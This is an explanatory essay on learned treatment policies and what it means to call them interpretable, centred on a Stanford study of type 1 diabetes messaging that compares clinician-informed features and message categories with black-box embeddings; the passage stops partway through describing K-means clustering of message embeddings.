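# Testing whether clinician-informed states and actions make a learned treatment policy interpretable

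## What a learned treatment policy is and what calling it interpretable can mean

A treatment policy is a rule that takes a description of a patient and returns a treatment. Clinical guidelines contain many such rules, and doctors use many more that are unwritten. A learned treatment policy is one that a computer program derives from data, usually the records of past patients. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies of reinforcement learning, one family of methods for deriving these policies. Most of the studies were in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health, and the review found a sharp rise in such work after 2020. It lists lack of transparency among the main obstacles to clinical use. A clinician who does not know which inputs a program used, or which outcome it was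 optimizing, may be unable to act on its advice.

One proposed remedy is to describe the patient and the treatment using quantities that clinicians already use, such as average glucose over the past week. This is called a clinician-informed representation. The alternative is a black-box embedding, a list of numbers that a program has learned to compute from raw data and that has no stated clinical meaning. A policy built on quantities that clinicians can name seems easier to understand, but the extent to which this is true depends on what understanding a policy means, and researchers have meant several things by it.

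### State, action, reward and policy

A hypothetical 13-year-old girl with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, so she doses it herself. She wears a continuous glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes, and her clinic tracks her time in range (TIR), the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Her TIR fell from 70% two weeks ago to 52% last week, mostly because of high readings after dinner. A diabetes educator looks at the chart and writes to her, suggesting a larger dose of insulin before dinner. Over the following week, her TIR rises to 60%.

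Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions. In its terms, the girl's condition at the moment of the decision is the state, and the message is the action. Sending nothing is also an action, written 0. The reward is a number that scores what came next, here a gain of 8 percentage points. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, define it as a function that assigns a probability to every available action in every state. In the simplest case, the policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

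Raw data on a patient's condition and treatment must be converted into a form the policy can use. Two weeks of glucose readings make 4,032 numbers, and the educator's message is free text. A state representation summarizes the patient's condition in a smaller set of numbers, and an action representation sorts treatments into categories or quantities. Researchers usually choose both before training the policy, and their choices limit which patients and treatments it can distinguish. If the state includes only average glucose, the policy has to treat two girls with the same average alike, even if one has highs after dinner and the other has them overnight.

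The choice of reward also involves a judgement. TIR counts glucose readings of 50 and 200 the same way, as out of range, although very low glucose often needs immediate help. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the demand for interpretability to such gaps between the goal a system optimises and the goal people have. Their medical example is a system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drug. Because the reward doesn't capture everything that matters, somebody has to examine how the policy reaches its recommendations as well as check its score.

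### Learning from decisions already made

A program should not learn to treat patients by trial and error. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the usual alternative, offline reinforcement learning, which uses data that clinicians have already produced. Those data reflect how the clinicians made decisions. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) gives the standard term, behaviour policy, for the patterns in how treatment decisions depend on the available information, across all the physicians and patients in the records.

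The educator wrote to the girl because her TIR had just dropped by 18 points. A week that bad is partly bad luck, so the next one will tend to be better whether or not anybody writes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Clinicians send messages mostly after bad weeks, so a program that credits this message with the full 8 points will overrate messages in general. Comparing the girl with patients in a similar condition who received no message corrects for this, but only to the extent that the data record what led clinicians to write. The records also contain no evidence about treatments that clinicians never tried in a given kind of patient.

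### One decision or a sequence

Yu and colleagues set out the general framework for learning policies, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The value of following a policy π from state s is the expected discounted sum of everything that follows:

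V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

A method that maximises this sum can accept a worse outcome this week if it leads to better ones in later months. Frommeyer and colleagues point to treatments that have no immediate benefit but help the patient more when combined with a later treatment. A doctor treating sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection, faces this kind of problem because each dose of fluid changes the patient's condition before the next decision.

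If γ is 0, only the first reward counts, so the best action is the one with the largest expected immediate gain. This approach, called one-step targeting, needs far less data because it doesn't require estimating how patients move between states. Its choices are also simpler to explain. If a clinician asks why the program picked a patient, the answer is that she is expected to gain the most by next week. Under a sequential policy, the answer would have to include a forecast of her future states and of the policy's future recommendations.

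A one-step policy, which considers only the immediate effect of each action, can miss important long-run effects even in diabetes. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) reports an experiment on the UVa/Padova simulator, a computer model of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, with simulated patients monitored every 30 minutes. Raising the treatment threshold slightly had almost no effect on the glucose reading just after the insulin dose, but the effects accumulated into a clear benefit over the long run. Confidence intervals from a standard method that looks only at the immediate effect never contained the long-run effect. The gap between immediate and long-run effects need not be as large for weekly messages, which act more slowly than insulin doses, but a one-step policy provides no way to detect it.

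### Ranking patients by expected gain

One-step targeting rests on a quantity called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Write ρ(s, a) for the expected reward of patients in state s who receive action a. Then

τ(s, a) = ρ(s, a) − ρ(s, 0)

is the expected gain from the action over doing nothing, for patients in that state. Suppose that girls in our patient's condition improve by 8 points on average after a message about highs and by 5 points with no message. The CATE is 3 points, and the other 5 would have come anyway. For ρ(s, a) to have a definite value, all the treatments that share a category must have the same expected result for patients in the same state, so the definition already leans on a sensible choice of categories.

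The true values of τ are unknown, and a program has to estimate them. From the estimates, Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, build a policy for a clinic that can treat K patients out of N:

1. For each patient, find the action with the largest estimated gain.
2. Rank the patients by that gain.
3. Give the top K patients their best action, and everyone else no action.

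Suppose a clinic has four patients and time to send one message. If the best message for each patient would bring an estimated 6, 3, 1 and −2 points, the clinic messages the patient with the estimated gain of 6. The patient with −2 scores 0 in the ranking because doing nothing is also an option and is better than sending the message. Ferstad and colleagues prove that ranking patients by their true gains would give the highest average gain of any policy that treats at most K patients. They also prove that the policy based on estimates approaches this optimum as the number of patients grows, provided that the estimation error shrinks towards zero across all states and actions.

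Two features of this rule affect whether people can follow it. First, it ranks patients by how much they would gain from a message rather than by how ill they are, so a patient with terrible glucose whom a message would not help belongs near the bottom of the list. Second, the recommendation for one patient depends on all the others. The girl in our example, who stands to gain 3 points, gets a message in a quiet week but not in a week when many patients stand to gain more, so her chart alone is never quite enough to predict the policy's recommendation.

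The fixed K is also a simplification. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) treats the case where capacity changes, for example when today's hospital admissions delay tomorrow's. The solution keeps the ranking by estimated benefit and moves the cut-off according to how busy the system is.

### The diabetes study

Ferstad and colleagues presented their study at the Machine Learning for Health symposium in December 2024. The study is a good test case for clinician-informed representations because it compares them directly with black-box embeddings on the same patients, and because the clinic involved already had a working system.

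That system is Timely Interventions for Diabetes Excellence (TIDE), a dashboard at Stanford on which clinicians review patients' glucose data. *A Quantitative Framework for Evaluating the Performance* (Kurtzig, Addala and colleagues, 2026) describes how TIDE checks each patient every week against thresholds from consensus guidelines. The girl in our example would meet two of them, a TIR below 65% and a drop of more than 15 points since the week before. Others concern low glucose and missing data. TIDE then ranks patients by urgency, and certified diabetes care and education specialists review the list. TIDE never proposes a dose. The specialist decides whether to write and what to recommend, within the limits of hospital policy, which allows changes of up to 10–20% or 1 unit of insulin (*Insulin dose adjustment policy for certified diabetes care and education specialists*).

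The list exists because clinicians have limited time to review patients. *Algorithm-Enabled, Personalized Glucose Management for Type 1 Diabetes at the Population Scale* (Scheinker, Gu and colleagues, 2022), an early evaluation, reported that a review with a message took four and a half minutes per patient. Over seven weeks, TIDE flagged 242 of the 245 cases in which a specialist thought a message appropriate, and it cut the number of patients to review by 43%. The learned policies therefore followed a system that already worked fairly well and whose thresholds anyone can read.

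The data cover 281 patients from three trials. Two of the trials, a pilot that began enrolling in 2018 and Study 1, belong to Stanford's 4T programme for young people with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes. Prahalad, Scheinker and colleagues (2024) published the results of Study 1 in *Equitable implementation of a precision digital health program for glucose management*. *Overcoming Barriers to Diabetes Technology in Youth with Type 1 Diabetes* describes the third, TIPS, as a programme that gives publicly insured youths monitors and remote support. The average patient was 12 or 13 years old and had about 700 days of data and 35 to 41 messages, depending on the group.

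For each patient and day, the raw state consists of the previous two weeks of glucose readings (288 a day for 14 days, or 4,032 values) and demographic facts such as age and insulin pump use. Two weeks of readings from one patient contain about 14 times as many numbers as the study has patients, so the choice of representation matters a great deal. The raw action is the text of the message that a clinician sent that day, or 0 if there was none. The reward is the change in TIR from the week before to the week after. Ferstad and colleagues estimate how each policy would perform if it could treat a quarter of the patients, which is roughly their clinic's capacity.

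They split the data by patient: 91 for training, 95 for choosing among candidate policies and 95 for a final check. Splitting by day would have put data from the same child in more than one set, and a policy could then have scored well by learning the quirks of individual children.

From this material they built policies on several representations. Some used features and message types that clinicians recognise, and others were learned from the raw readings and texts. They concluded that policies learned from clinician-informed representations had a larger estimated benefit and were more interpretable. One can estimate the benefit from past records, with all the difficulties they bring, but testing whether a policy is more interpretable first requires a definition of interpretability.

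### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers call their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that an all-purpose definition can exist, since what counts as interpretable varies by field. For a treatment policy, it helps to separate four claims.

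In the weakest sense, a policy is interpretable if its inputs have clinical meaning, so that a clinician can name every quantity in the state and every category of action. Lipton calls the broader property decomposability, which holds when each input, parameter and calculation of a model has an intuitive explanation. Anonymous or heavily engineered features rule it out. But clearly named inputs don't guarantee intuitive parameters or calculations. Lipton observes that a model may link flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the other inputs include old age or a weak immune system. The weight on vaccination can therefore mislead even though the input itself is easy to understand.

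A stronger claim is that the policy relies on those inputs, and in the way their names suggest. Lipton retells the standard cautionary example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needs care would have taken that treatment away from them. The meaning of "asthma" was clear, but people discovered the danger only when they examined how the model used it.

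It is hard to find out which inputs a model relies on when those inputs are correlated. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the simple model could match the scores while using entirely different inputs. Similarly, if a plot of a treatment policy's recommendations against TIR shows a slope, the policy may be using TIR or something correlated with it. Rudin would call such a plot a summary of the predictions rather than an explanation.

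Calling a policy interpretable can also mean that a person can read the whole rule. For Lipton, a model is transparent in the strictest sense if someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than its type, so a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin suggests sparsity as a useful measure for structured data, because people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Rudin also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only light constraints on their form, such as one whose output must rise with a certain input. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is at the transparent end, and Rudin reports that it predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more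 factors. It is also possible to leave the original policy opaque and train a readable copy to imitate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such copies from policies that are understandable by their own form. Rudin objects that a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

The last claim is that a clinician can predict what the policy will recommend and correct it when it goes wrong. How well a person can predict a model's output is called its simulatability. Lipton treats this as something one can judge from the model's form. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe an experiment that measures it, in which people receive an input and an explanation and have to state the model's output. In a related task, they have to say what would need to change for the output to be different. To correct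 a recommendation, a person also needs to know which relevant facts the model didn't use. COMPAS does not take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it. In the clinic, the missing fact might be that the girl had the flu last week. Her educator can allow for that only if it is clear that the policy didn't have this information.

None of these claims implies the others. A policy may use only TIR and pump use but combine them through hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to work through by hand. Anyone can read a rule with two branches, but they learn nothing about the patient if it splits on the third coordinate of an embedding. Someone who has watched an opaque policy for a year may predict its actions quite well. Choosing clinician-informed representations makes the claim about inputs true almost by definition, but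 how much it supports the other three is an open question.

Each claim calls for its own evidence:

| Claim | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The inputs have clinical meaning | Inspecting the features and treatment categories; correlations between states and actions; probes, which check whether an embedding holds known clinical features |
| The policy relies on them | Changing or removing a feature and watching the recommendations; agreement with clinical guidelines, as indirect evidence |
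| A person can read the whole rule | The size and form of the decision rule; how faithfully a readable copy matches the original |
| A clinician can predict and correct it | Experiments in which clinicians forecast recommendations and catch errors |

The table contains no estimates of benefit. How well people understand a policy does not determine whether it helps patients.

Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the claim should match the type of evaluation. They distinguish tests with real users on the real task, tests with people on a simplified task, and tests without people, which use a measurable property such as sparsity as a proxy for understanding. The proxy is sound only if earlier experiments with people have shown that it tracks understanding. Ferstad and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with correlations and with plots of predicted benefit against clinical features, both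 of which are tests without people. Such evidence can support claims about the inputs and, less directly, about what the policy does with them, but only a test with diabetes educators can show whether they could foresee the policy's choices.

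## Choosing how to describe the patient

In the diabetes study, Ferstad and colleagues tried five state representations. Three are lists of features that clinicians already use. The other two, TS2Vec and UMAP, are black-box embeddings of the glucose readings, named after the methods that produce them.

### The clinical lists

The full list has 48 features. Most describe glucose over the past 7 or 14 days: the mean and the shares of readings that were in range, high (above 180 mg/dL), very high (above 250), low (below 70) or very low (below 54). Some features cover only the day or the night, and others give the change since the week before. Eleven cover other facts about the patient, including age, insurance, months since diagnosis, insulin pump use and days since the last message.

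A clinician could name every item on this list, but 48 is well beyond the seven or so that Rudin thinks people can hold in mind. Many items also overlap. Half the readings in TIR over 14 days are also in TIR over 7 days, so a model can shift weight between the two with little effect on its predictions, which makes either weight hard to interpret on its own.

Ferstad and colleagues selected the second list computationally, by training a model to predict the reward (the change in TIR) and keeping the 14 features that most influenced its predictions. This criterion can favour the wrong features, because a targeting policy needs features that distinguish patients a message will help from those it won't. For example, because of regression to the mean, a large drop in TIR predicts a rebound with or without a message, so it would be selected even if messages helped every patient equally. The chosen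 14 include both the latest change in TIR and a flag for large drops. These may well affect how much a message helps, but their selection isn't evidence that they do.

The TIDE subset consists of 13 features that clinicians see on the dashboard when they review patients. Four are yes-or-no flags:

- TIR below 65%
- a drop in TIR of more than 15 percentage points since the week before
- more than 4% of the week's readings below 70 mg/dL
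- more than 1% of the week's readings below 54 mg/dL

Over a full week, 4% is almost seven hours and 1% is about an hour and forty minutes. The other nine features are mean glucose, the shares of readings in range, low and very low, the change in TIR, pump use, and three indicators of which trial the patient joined.

The 13-year-old's highs came mostly after dinner, but the TIDE subset has no feature for the time of day. Even the full list separates only day (6 am to 10 pm) from night. A policy built on either list can't distinguish her from a girl whose glucose rises after breakfast. The named features have an advantage here, because an educator who reads the list can see that mealtimes are missing and allow for it.

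The trial indicators fit less well. Their names are easy to understand, but they have no physiological meaning and probably stand in for differences in insurance and time since diagnosis. A policy that relied on them would be hard to justify to a family, and it would be unclear what values to enter for a patient who had joined none of the trials.

### How TS2Vec and UMAP work

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TS2Vec*, introduced a general method for turning any time series into a list of numbers. Applied to glucose, it trains a neural network as follows:

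1. Cut two overlapping stretches from a patient's trace, for example days 1–10 and days 5–14.
2. Turn each reading into a longer vector, and blank out a random half of these vectors in each stretch.
3. Pass both stretches through the network, which combines each moment with others at increasing distances and outputs one vector per moment.
4. Every moment in days 5–10 now has two vectors, one from each stretch. Adjust the network so that these two match each other better than they match the vectors of other moments or other traces.
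5. Merge neighbouring moments in pairs, keeping the larger value of each coordinate, and repeat the comparison on the shortened series until a single vector remains.

For a moment t with vectors r_t and r′_t from the two stretches, the part of the loss that compares moments is

ℓ(t) = −log [ exp(r_t · r′_t) / ( Σ_u exp(r_t · r′_u) + Σ_{u≠t} exp(r_t · r_u) ) ]

where u runs over all the moments in the overlap. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way, so the loss approaches zero when the two views of one moment match far better than any other pair. A second loss of the same form compares different traces at the same moment. After training, the summary of a trace is the highest value that each coordinate reaches at any time in the two weeks.

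Neither loss uses insulin, messages or TIR. Training favours features that distinguish one moment or trace from another, and these may not be the features that matter for treatment. TIR is also a kind of average, whereas the final summary keeps peaks. The network could learn to compute something like an average, because its widest filters span days of readings, but the training doesn't specifically reward this.

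UMAP starts from distances between whole traces. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe a way to compress data into a few dimensions while keeping similar items together. The program treats each two-week trace as a point in a space with 4,032 dimensions and finds its k nearest neighbours. It connects the point to each neighbour with a weight

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ)/σ)

where d is the distance to that neighbour, ρ is the distance to the nearest one, and σ is a scale set so that the point's weights add up to log₂k. The nearest neighbour therefore gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls for those further away. Two traces may assign each other different weights, a and b, which the program combines into a + b − ab, so 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.9. It then arranges the points in a space with far fewer dimensions, pulling connected points together and pushing randomly chosen others apart.

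With the usual straight-line distance, this method compares traces one time slot at a time. Suppose two girls have identical highs after dinner, but one eats at six and the other at eight. The distance between their traces may be large even though an educator would see the same problem in both.

McInnes and colleagues write that the dimensions of their method "have no specific meaning", and its output changes from run to run. Where interpretability is critical, they recommend linear methods such as principal component analysis, in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of the original values. Plotting those weights over the two weeks could show, for instance, that a coordinate mostly reflects evenings. Ferstad and colleagues did not include a linear embedding, so their black-box baselines lack the kind of learned summary that would have been easiest to interpret.

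| State representation | Size | How the researchers obtained it | Facts beyond glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clinical list | 48 | Standard glucose measures plus patient details | Age, sex, insurance, pump use and others |
| Learned subset | 14 | Features that best predict the change in TIR | Pump use, automated insulin delivery, months since diagnosis |
| TIDE subset | 13 | Features that clinicians see on the dashboard | Pump use, trial |
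| TS2Vec | 8 | Neural network trained on glucose traces | None reported |
| UMAP | 4 | Compression that preserves neighbours | None reported |

### Whether the comparison is fair

The embeddings were trained on data from 91 patients, with an average of 734 days each. That makes about 67,000 two-week windows, but windows from consecutive days share 13 of their 14 days, so they hold much less information than the same number of independent windows would. The clinical features needed no such training. They draw on years of clinical work and on consensus guidelines, and so indirectly on far more patients than the study had.

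The comparison therefore tests whether prior knowledge helps when data are scarce, which is a useful question for a clinic of this size. It can't show whether embeddings would still do worse with more data, and Ferstad and colleagues acknowledge that any algorithm would probably need a very large amount of data to learn meaningful states from the raw traces.

They also put modest effort into the embeddings. They trained TS2Vec with its default settings, except for the output size and training length. One pass through the data gave about the same results as two or three. They set the output to 8 numbers and report no test of other sizes. Yue and colleagues used 320 in their classification benchmarks. A longer vector might have kept more of the trace, but it would have been harder to learn from with so few patients. For UMAP, they tried 1 to 10 dimensions and chose the 4 that best predicted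 rewards in the training data. This criterion has the same weakness as the one used to choose the learned subset.

*Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) describes an encoder, pretrained on synthetic series, that turns a single series such as a glucose trace into 320 numbers without further training. A clinic could use it instead of training its own encoder on glucose traces from 91 patients, but would still need those patients' records to learn how the 320 numbers relate to the benefit of a message.

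The embeddings seem to contain less information than the clinical lists, which is a more serious problem for the claim about interpretability. Ferstad and colleagues describe both embeddings as summaries of two weeks of glucose readings and do not report adding any other facts. If they added none, the policies built on the embeddings had no direct information about pump use, age or time since diagnosis, while all three clinical lists include pump use. The comparison then changes both whether the inputs have names and which facts they cover. A policy that doesn't receive pump use can't respond to it directly, even if all its inputs have names. Adding the same patient facts to every representation would separate the two explanations.

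### How much of the past to include

For other conditions with far more data, hand-made and learned descriptions perform almost equally well. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson and colleagues) compared eight ways of representing a patient's history. Its models predicted what clinicians would do (the behaviour policy), not which treatment works best. The study covers MRI scans for 1,605 patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease, drug choice for 4,391 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and intensive care for 20,932 patients with sepsis and 7,977 with flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

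The three simplest states contain only the current observations, only the previous treatment, or both. A fourth summarises the whole history by taking the sum, average or maximum of each measurement. For example, an arthritis patient whose disease activity scored 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1 over five visits has a maximum of 10.5, which gives the worst score but not when it occurred. Three richer states combine this summary with the current observations and the latest one, two or three treatments. The longer versions also include earlier observations. The eighth is the full history, which only models designed for sequences can take as input.

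The scores below are AUROC percentages, which measure how reliably a model assigns higher probabilities to cases where clinicians took an action than to cases where they didn't. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. "Summary" means the current observations, the last treatment and the summed history.

| Condition | Logistic regression, current observations | Logistic regression, summary | Decision tree, summary | Neural network, summary | Prototype network, full history | Recurrent network, full history |
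|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 56.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 66.7 | 68.0 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 61.7 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Sepsis | 82.1 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| COPD | 77.9 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.5 |

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. In sepsis, its score rises from 82.1 to 91.9 with the richer, hand-made summary. A recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the full history, scores 95.7. An ordinary neural network scores 95.3 on the hand-made summary, so most of the remaining gap comes from logistic regression's simple formula rather than from describing the patient with named features.

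Average scores do not show some weaknesses. In arthritis, the previous treatment alone gives a score of 94.7, presumably because most patients stay on the drug they have. A model can score well by predicting no change and still be poor at predicting when a doctor will change treatment. For sepsis, Matsson and colleagues grouped patients by how fast NEWS2, a standard early-warning score, was changing. They compared logistic regression on the previous treatment with the prototype network, which relates each patient to a few typical ones. The regression scored 9–11% lower than the network where NEWS2 was changing fastest and about 7% lower in two steadier groups. With the richer summary, the gap was about 3% in all four groups.

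The TIDE subset has no treatment history, while the full list includes days since the last message. In the subset, two girls with the same glucose look identical even if one received a message last week and the other has not heard from the clinic in months.

Matsson and colleagues compared how well logistic regression, decision trees and prototype networks fit the data. They did not measure interpretability but classed these models as interpretable by type, although a near-optimal decision tree for switches of arthritis treatment needed around 30 leaves. Their results remove the objection that clinician-informed states must discard information a model needs to predict treatment, but they do not establish whether the resulting models are easier for clinicians to use.

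### Choosing features by the decisions they affect

A feature that helps predict what clinicians do or how patients fare may still be useless for choosing a treatment. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a more direct criterion. The method starts with a bank of yes-or-no features, called concepts. The four TIDE flags are features of this kind. A concept is relevant to decisions if removing it would make the policy confuse states that call for different actions.

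To make this precise, they use Q(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q under any single action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest such distance between any two states that share the same values on all the chosen concepts. If ε is small, the concepts lump together only states with similar prospects under every action. When Q comes from the best policy on the full state, a result from earlier work on state abstraction limits what the simplification can cost:

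V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

Here V* is the value of the best policy that uses the full state, V_c is the value of the best policy that uses only the chosen concepts, and γ is the discount factor.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states in a loop. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1, states 2 and 4 give none, and at each step the policy can stay or move left or right. The policy can use only one concept to describe the state. If that concept is whether the state's number is even, the policy can stay in odd states and move from even ones, and it receives 9.5 on average. If the concept is whether the number is divisible by 3, the policy can't distinguish states 1, 2 and 4. It should stay in state 1 and move from states 2 and 4, but it has to do the same thing in all three, so it receives only 9.1.

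These figures match a discount factor of 0.9, and the bound is loose in this example. The concept of divisibility by 3 has an abstraction error of 1.9, so the bound allows a loss of up to 380. The actual loss is at most 0.9 from any starting state, and no policy can earn more than 10. For long sequences of decisions, the bound may therefore rank sets of concepts without giving a useful estimate of the loss each would cause.

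For one-step targeting, γ is 0 and the bound shrinks to 2ε. Suppose the features group patients together only if their expected changes in TIR differ by at most 1 point, whichever message they get. If the clinic could write to everyone, using these features would lose at most 2 points of TIR per patient. This bound is much more informative, although 2 points is large compared with the 3 points the girl stands to gain from her message.

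The distance has a drawback for choosing whom to message. Suppose that without a message, one patient's TIR will rise by 5 points and another's won't change, and that a message would add 3 points for each. Their distance is 5, so the method may use a concept to distinguish them, although the clinic should treat them alike. Raman and colleagues partly address this by also requiring the chosen concepts to separate most pairs (75% by default) of states that have different best actions. Measuring distance by the gains themselves would be more natural for a clinic that ranks patients by expected gain.

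The method also needs values of Q before it can choose concepts. In the experiments, these came from policies that the researchers had already trained on the full state. If the estimates of Q are off by up to δ, the abstraction error of the chosen set can exceed the best achievable by up to 4δ. A simulator can supply enough data to keep δ small. In the diabetes study, the estimated effects of messages are the weak point, and errors in them could affect which concepts the method chooses.

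One test used the UVa/Padova diabetes simulator, where the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The concepts were thresholds on six quantities, such as current glucose, its recent trend and the insulin still active in the body. With a quarter of the concepts, the method achieved 44% more reward than the best of three simpler selection methods. In a separate comparison, the advantage was 24% with three concepts and 131% with ten. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on which raw reward counts as zero. Raman and colleagues chose −20, based on the performance of the policies they tested.

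They also compared automatic and human choices of concepts on a standard dataset of bird photographs. Their method selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. A much simpler method, which picks the concepts that vary most, also selected those 112, so the test provides little evidence about the benefit of decision relevance. No clinicians took part in either experiment. The results support using fewer named features without losing much reward, and they assume that a shorter list is easier to understand.

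### Embeddings with clinical meaning built in

A learned embedding can be partly interpretable. In *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to map patients with sepsis to points inside a ball. The centre stands for perfect health, a point's distance from the centre indicates the risk of death, and its direction from the centre indicates which organ system is failing.

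Training uses three patient states at a time. One is recorded at death or at discharge from intensive care, and the other two come from the last hours before a death and before a discharge. The network learns to place deaths near the surface and discharges near the centre. It also learns to place the states of two dying patients in different directions from the centre if their worst organ systems differ. The possible systems are heart and circulation, nervous system, liver and kidneys. The organ labels come from standard scores, so the directions have clinical meaning by design.

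The vector's length was a good measure of risk. It identified patients within 24 hours of death with an AUROC of 0.828 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), against 0.716 for SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. A model that used all 27 original inputs reached 0.847, so this single number kept most of the relevant information. In one patient, the vector also moved towards the region for nervous system failure a few hours before the organ scores changed, but one case isn't enough to tell how often such a warning would be right.

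A clinician can say what the embedding's length means but not how the network computed it from blood pressure and laboratory results. A policy that ranked patients by this length would rank them by how ill they are rather than by how much they would gain from treatment.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also used length to define rewards, giving policies credit for moving a patient towards the centre. When rewards depended only on survival or death, the policies recommended no treatment in 53% of states on average. With the two reward formulas based on length, this fell to 18% and 29%, compared with 28% for clinicians. The researchers regard the change as clinically sensible but do not claim that the new policies are better.

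Another approach is to let an expert choose among several learned descriptions. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) does this for models that first convert raw data into a few concepts and then predict from those alone. Many sets of concepts can predict equally well, and the one a program happens to find may make no sense to a doctor. The method therefore generates many sets, discards the inaccurate ones and shows the expert a small, varied selection. Once the expert accepts a concept, the program can look for others that work well with it.

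Brown and colleagues tested this on intensive-care data, where the task was to flag patients with at least two of five vital signs beyond a safe threshold. The method recovered concepts for four of the five without being given the thresholds, but missed blood pressure. The task was fairly easy because each concept was a cut-off on a single measurement that the method already received, whereas finding TIR in raw glucose data would require discovering a count across two thousand readings. The study also checked the proposed concepts against the predefined thresholds instead of asking experts to judge them, so it did not test whether doctors would recognise the concepts or agree on which to keep.

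## Choosing how to describe the treatment

A diabetes educator can write anything to a patient, but a policy has to choose from a fixed list of actions. A list that is too coarse groups together treatments that work differently, and one that is too fine leaves too few examples of each treatment in the records to learn from.

### From free text to four types of message

Ferstad and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, to label the clinicians' messages. Their prompt described eleven yes-or-no features and gave five labelled messages as examples.

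In one of the five, a clinician tells a patient that average glucose rose from 135 to 245 in a week, asks about the patient's routine, and lowers the bedtime correction target to 150. A correction dose is extra insulin for a high reading, and a lower target makes the dose larger. The table shows the researchers' labels for this message and, in the last column, Gemini's labels for a short note about a patient whose glucose averaged 390.

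| Feature | Share of all messages | Bedtime message | Note about the 390 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends changing an insulin dose | 18% | yes | yes |
| Changes long-acting insulin | 10% | no | yes |
| Recommends more correction doses | 4% | yes | no |
| Changes the carb ratio, which sets mealtime doses | 7% | no | no |
| Reminds the patient to take insulin before meals | 5% | no | no |
| Changes insulin at night | 11% | yes | yes |
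| Changes insulin during the day | 9% | no | no |
| Targets high glucose or low TIR | 17% | yes | yes |
| Targets low glucose | 15% | no | no |
| Mentions a recent visit | 6% | no | no |
| Mentions the patient's schedule | 6% | no | no |

Simple rules then sort the messages into four types: highs and lows, highs only, lows only, and other. A message counts as treating highs if it targets high glucose, recommends more correction doses or reminds the patient to take insulin before meals. It counts as treating lows if it targets low glucose. The bedtime message and the suggestion that the 13-year-old take more insulin before dinner are both "highs only".

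The rules leave out seven of the eleven features, including whether the message recommends a dose change. If the policy recommends a "highs only" message for the girl, her educator learns which problem to address but not whether to raise the dinner dose, change the long-acting insulin or send a reminder. That may be acceptable in a clinic where the educator makes those decisions anyway.

She learns much less from "other". The four features that the rules use cover at most 41% of messages, even if no message has more than one, so at least 59% must be "other". This type could include praise and appointment reminders as well as dose changes for which Gemini identified no target. The shares may be different in the data that the policies learned from, because the percentages imply about 25,000 labelled messages, while the study's averages imply that the 281 patients received about 10,700.

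### The same message as a cluster

For the black-box alternative, Ferstad and colleagues used PaLM 2, another Google language model, to turn each message into an embedding of 728 numbers. They then grouped the embeddings with K-means, a standard clustering method:

1. Choose four starting points, called centres.
2. Assign each training message to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the messages assigned to it.
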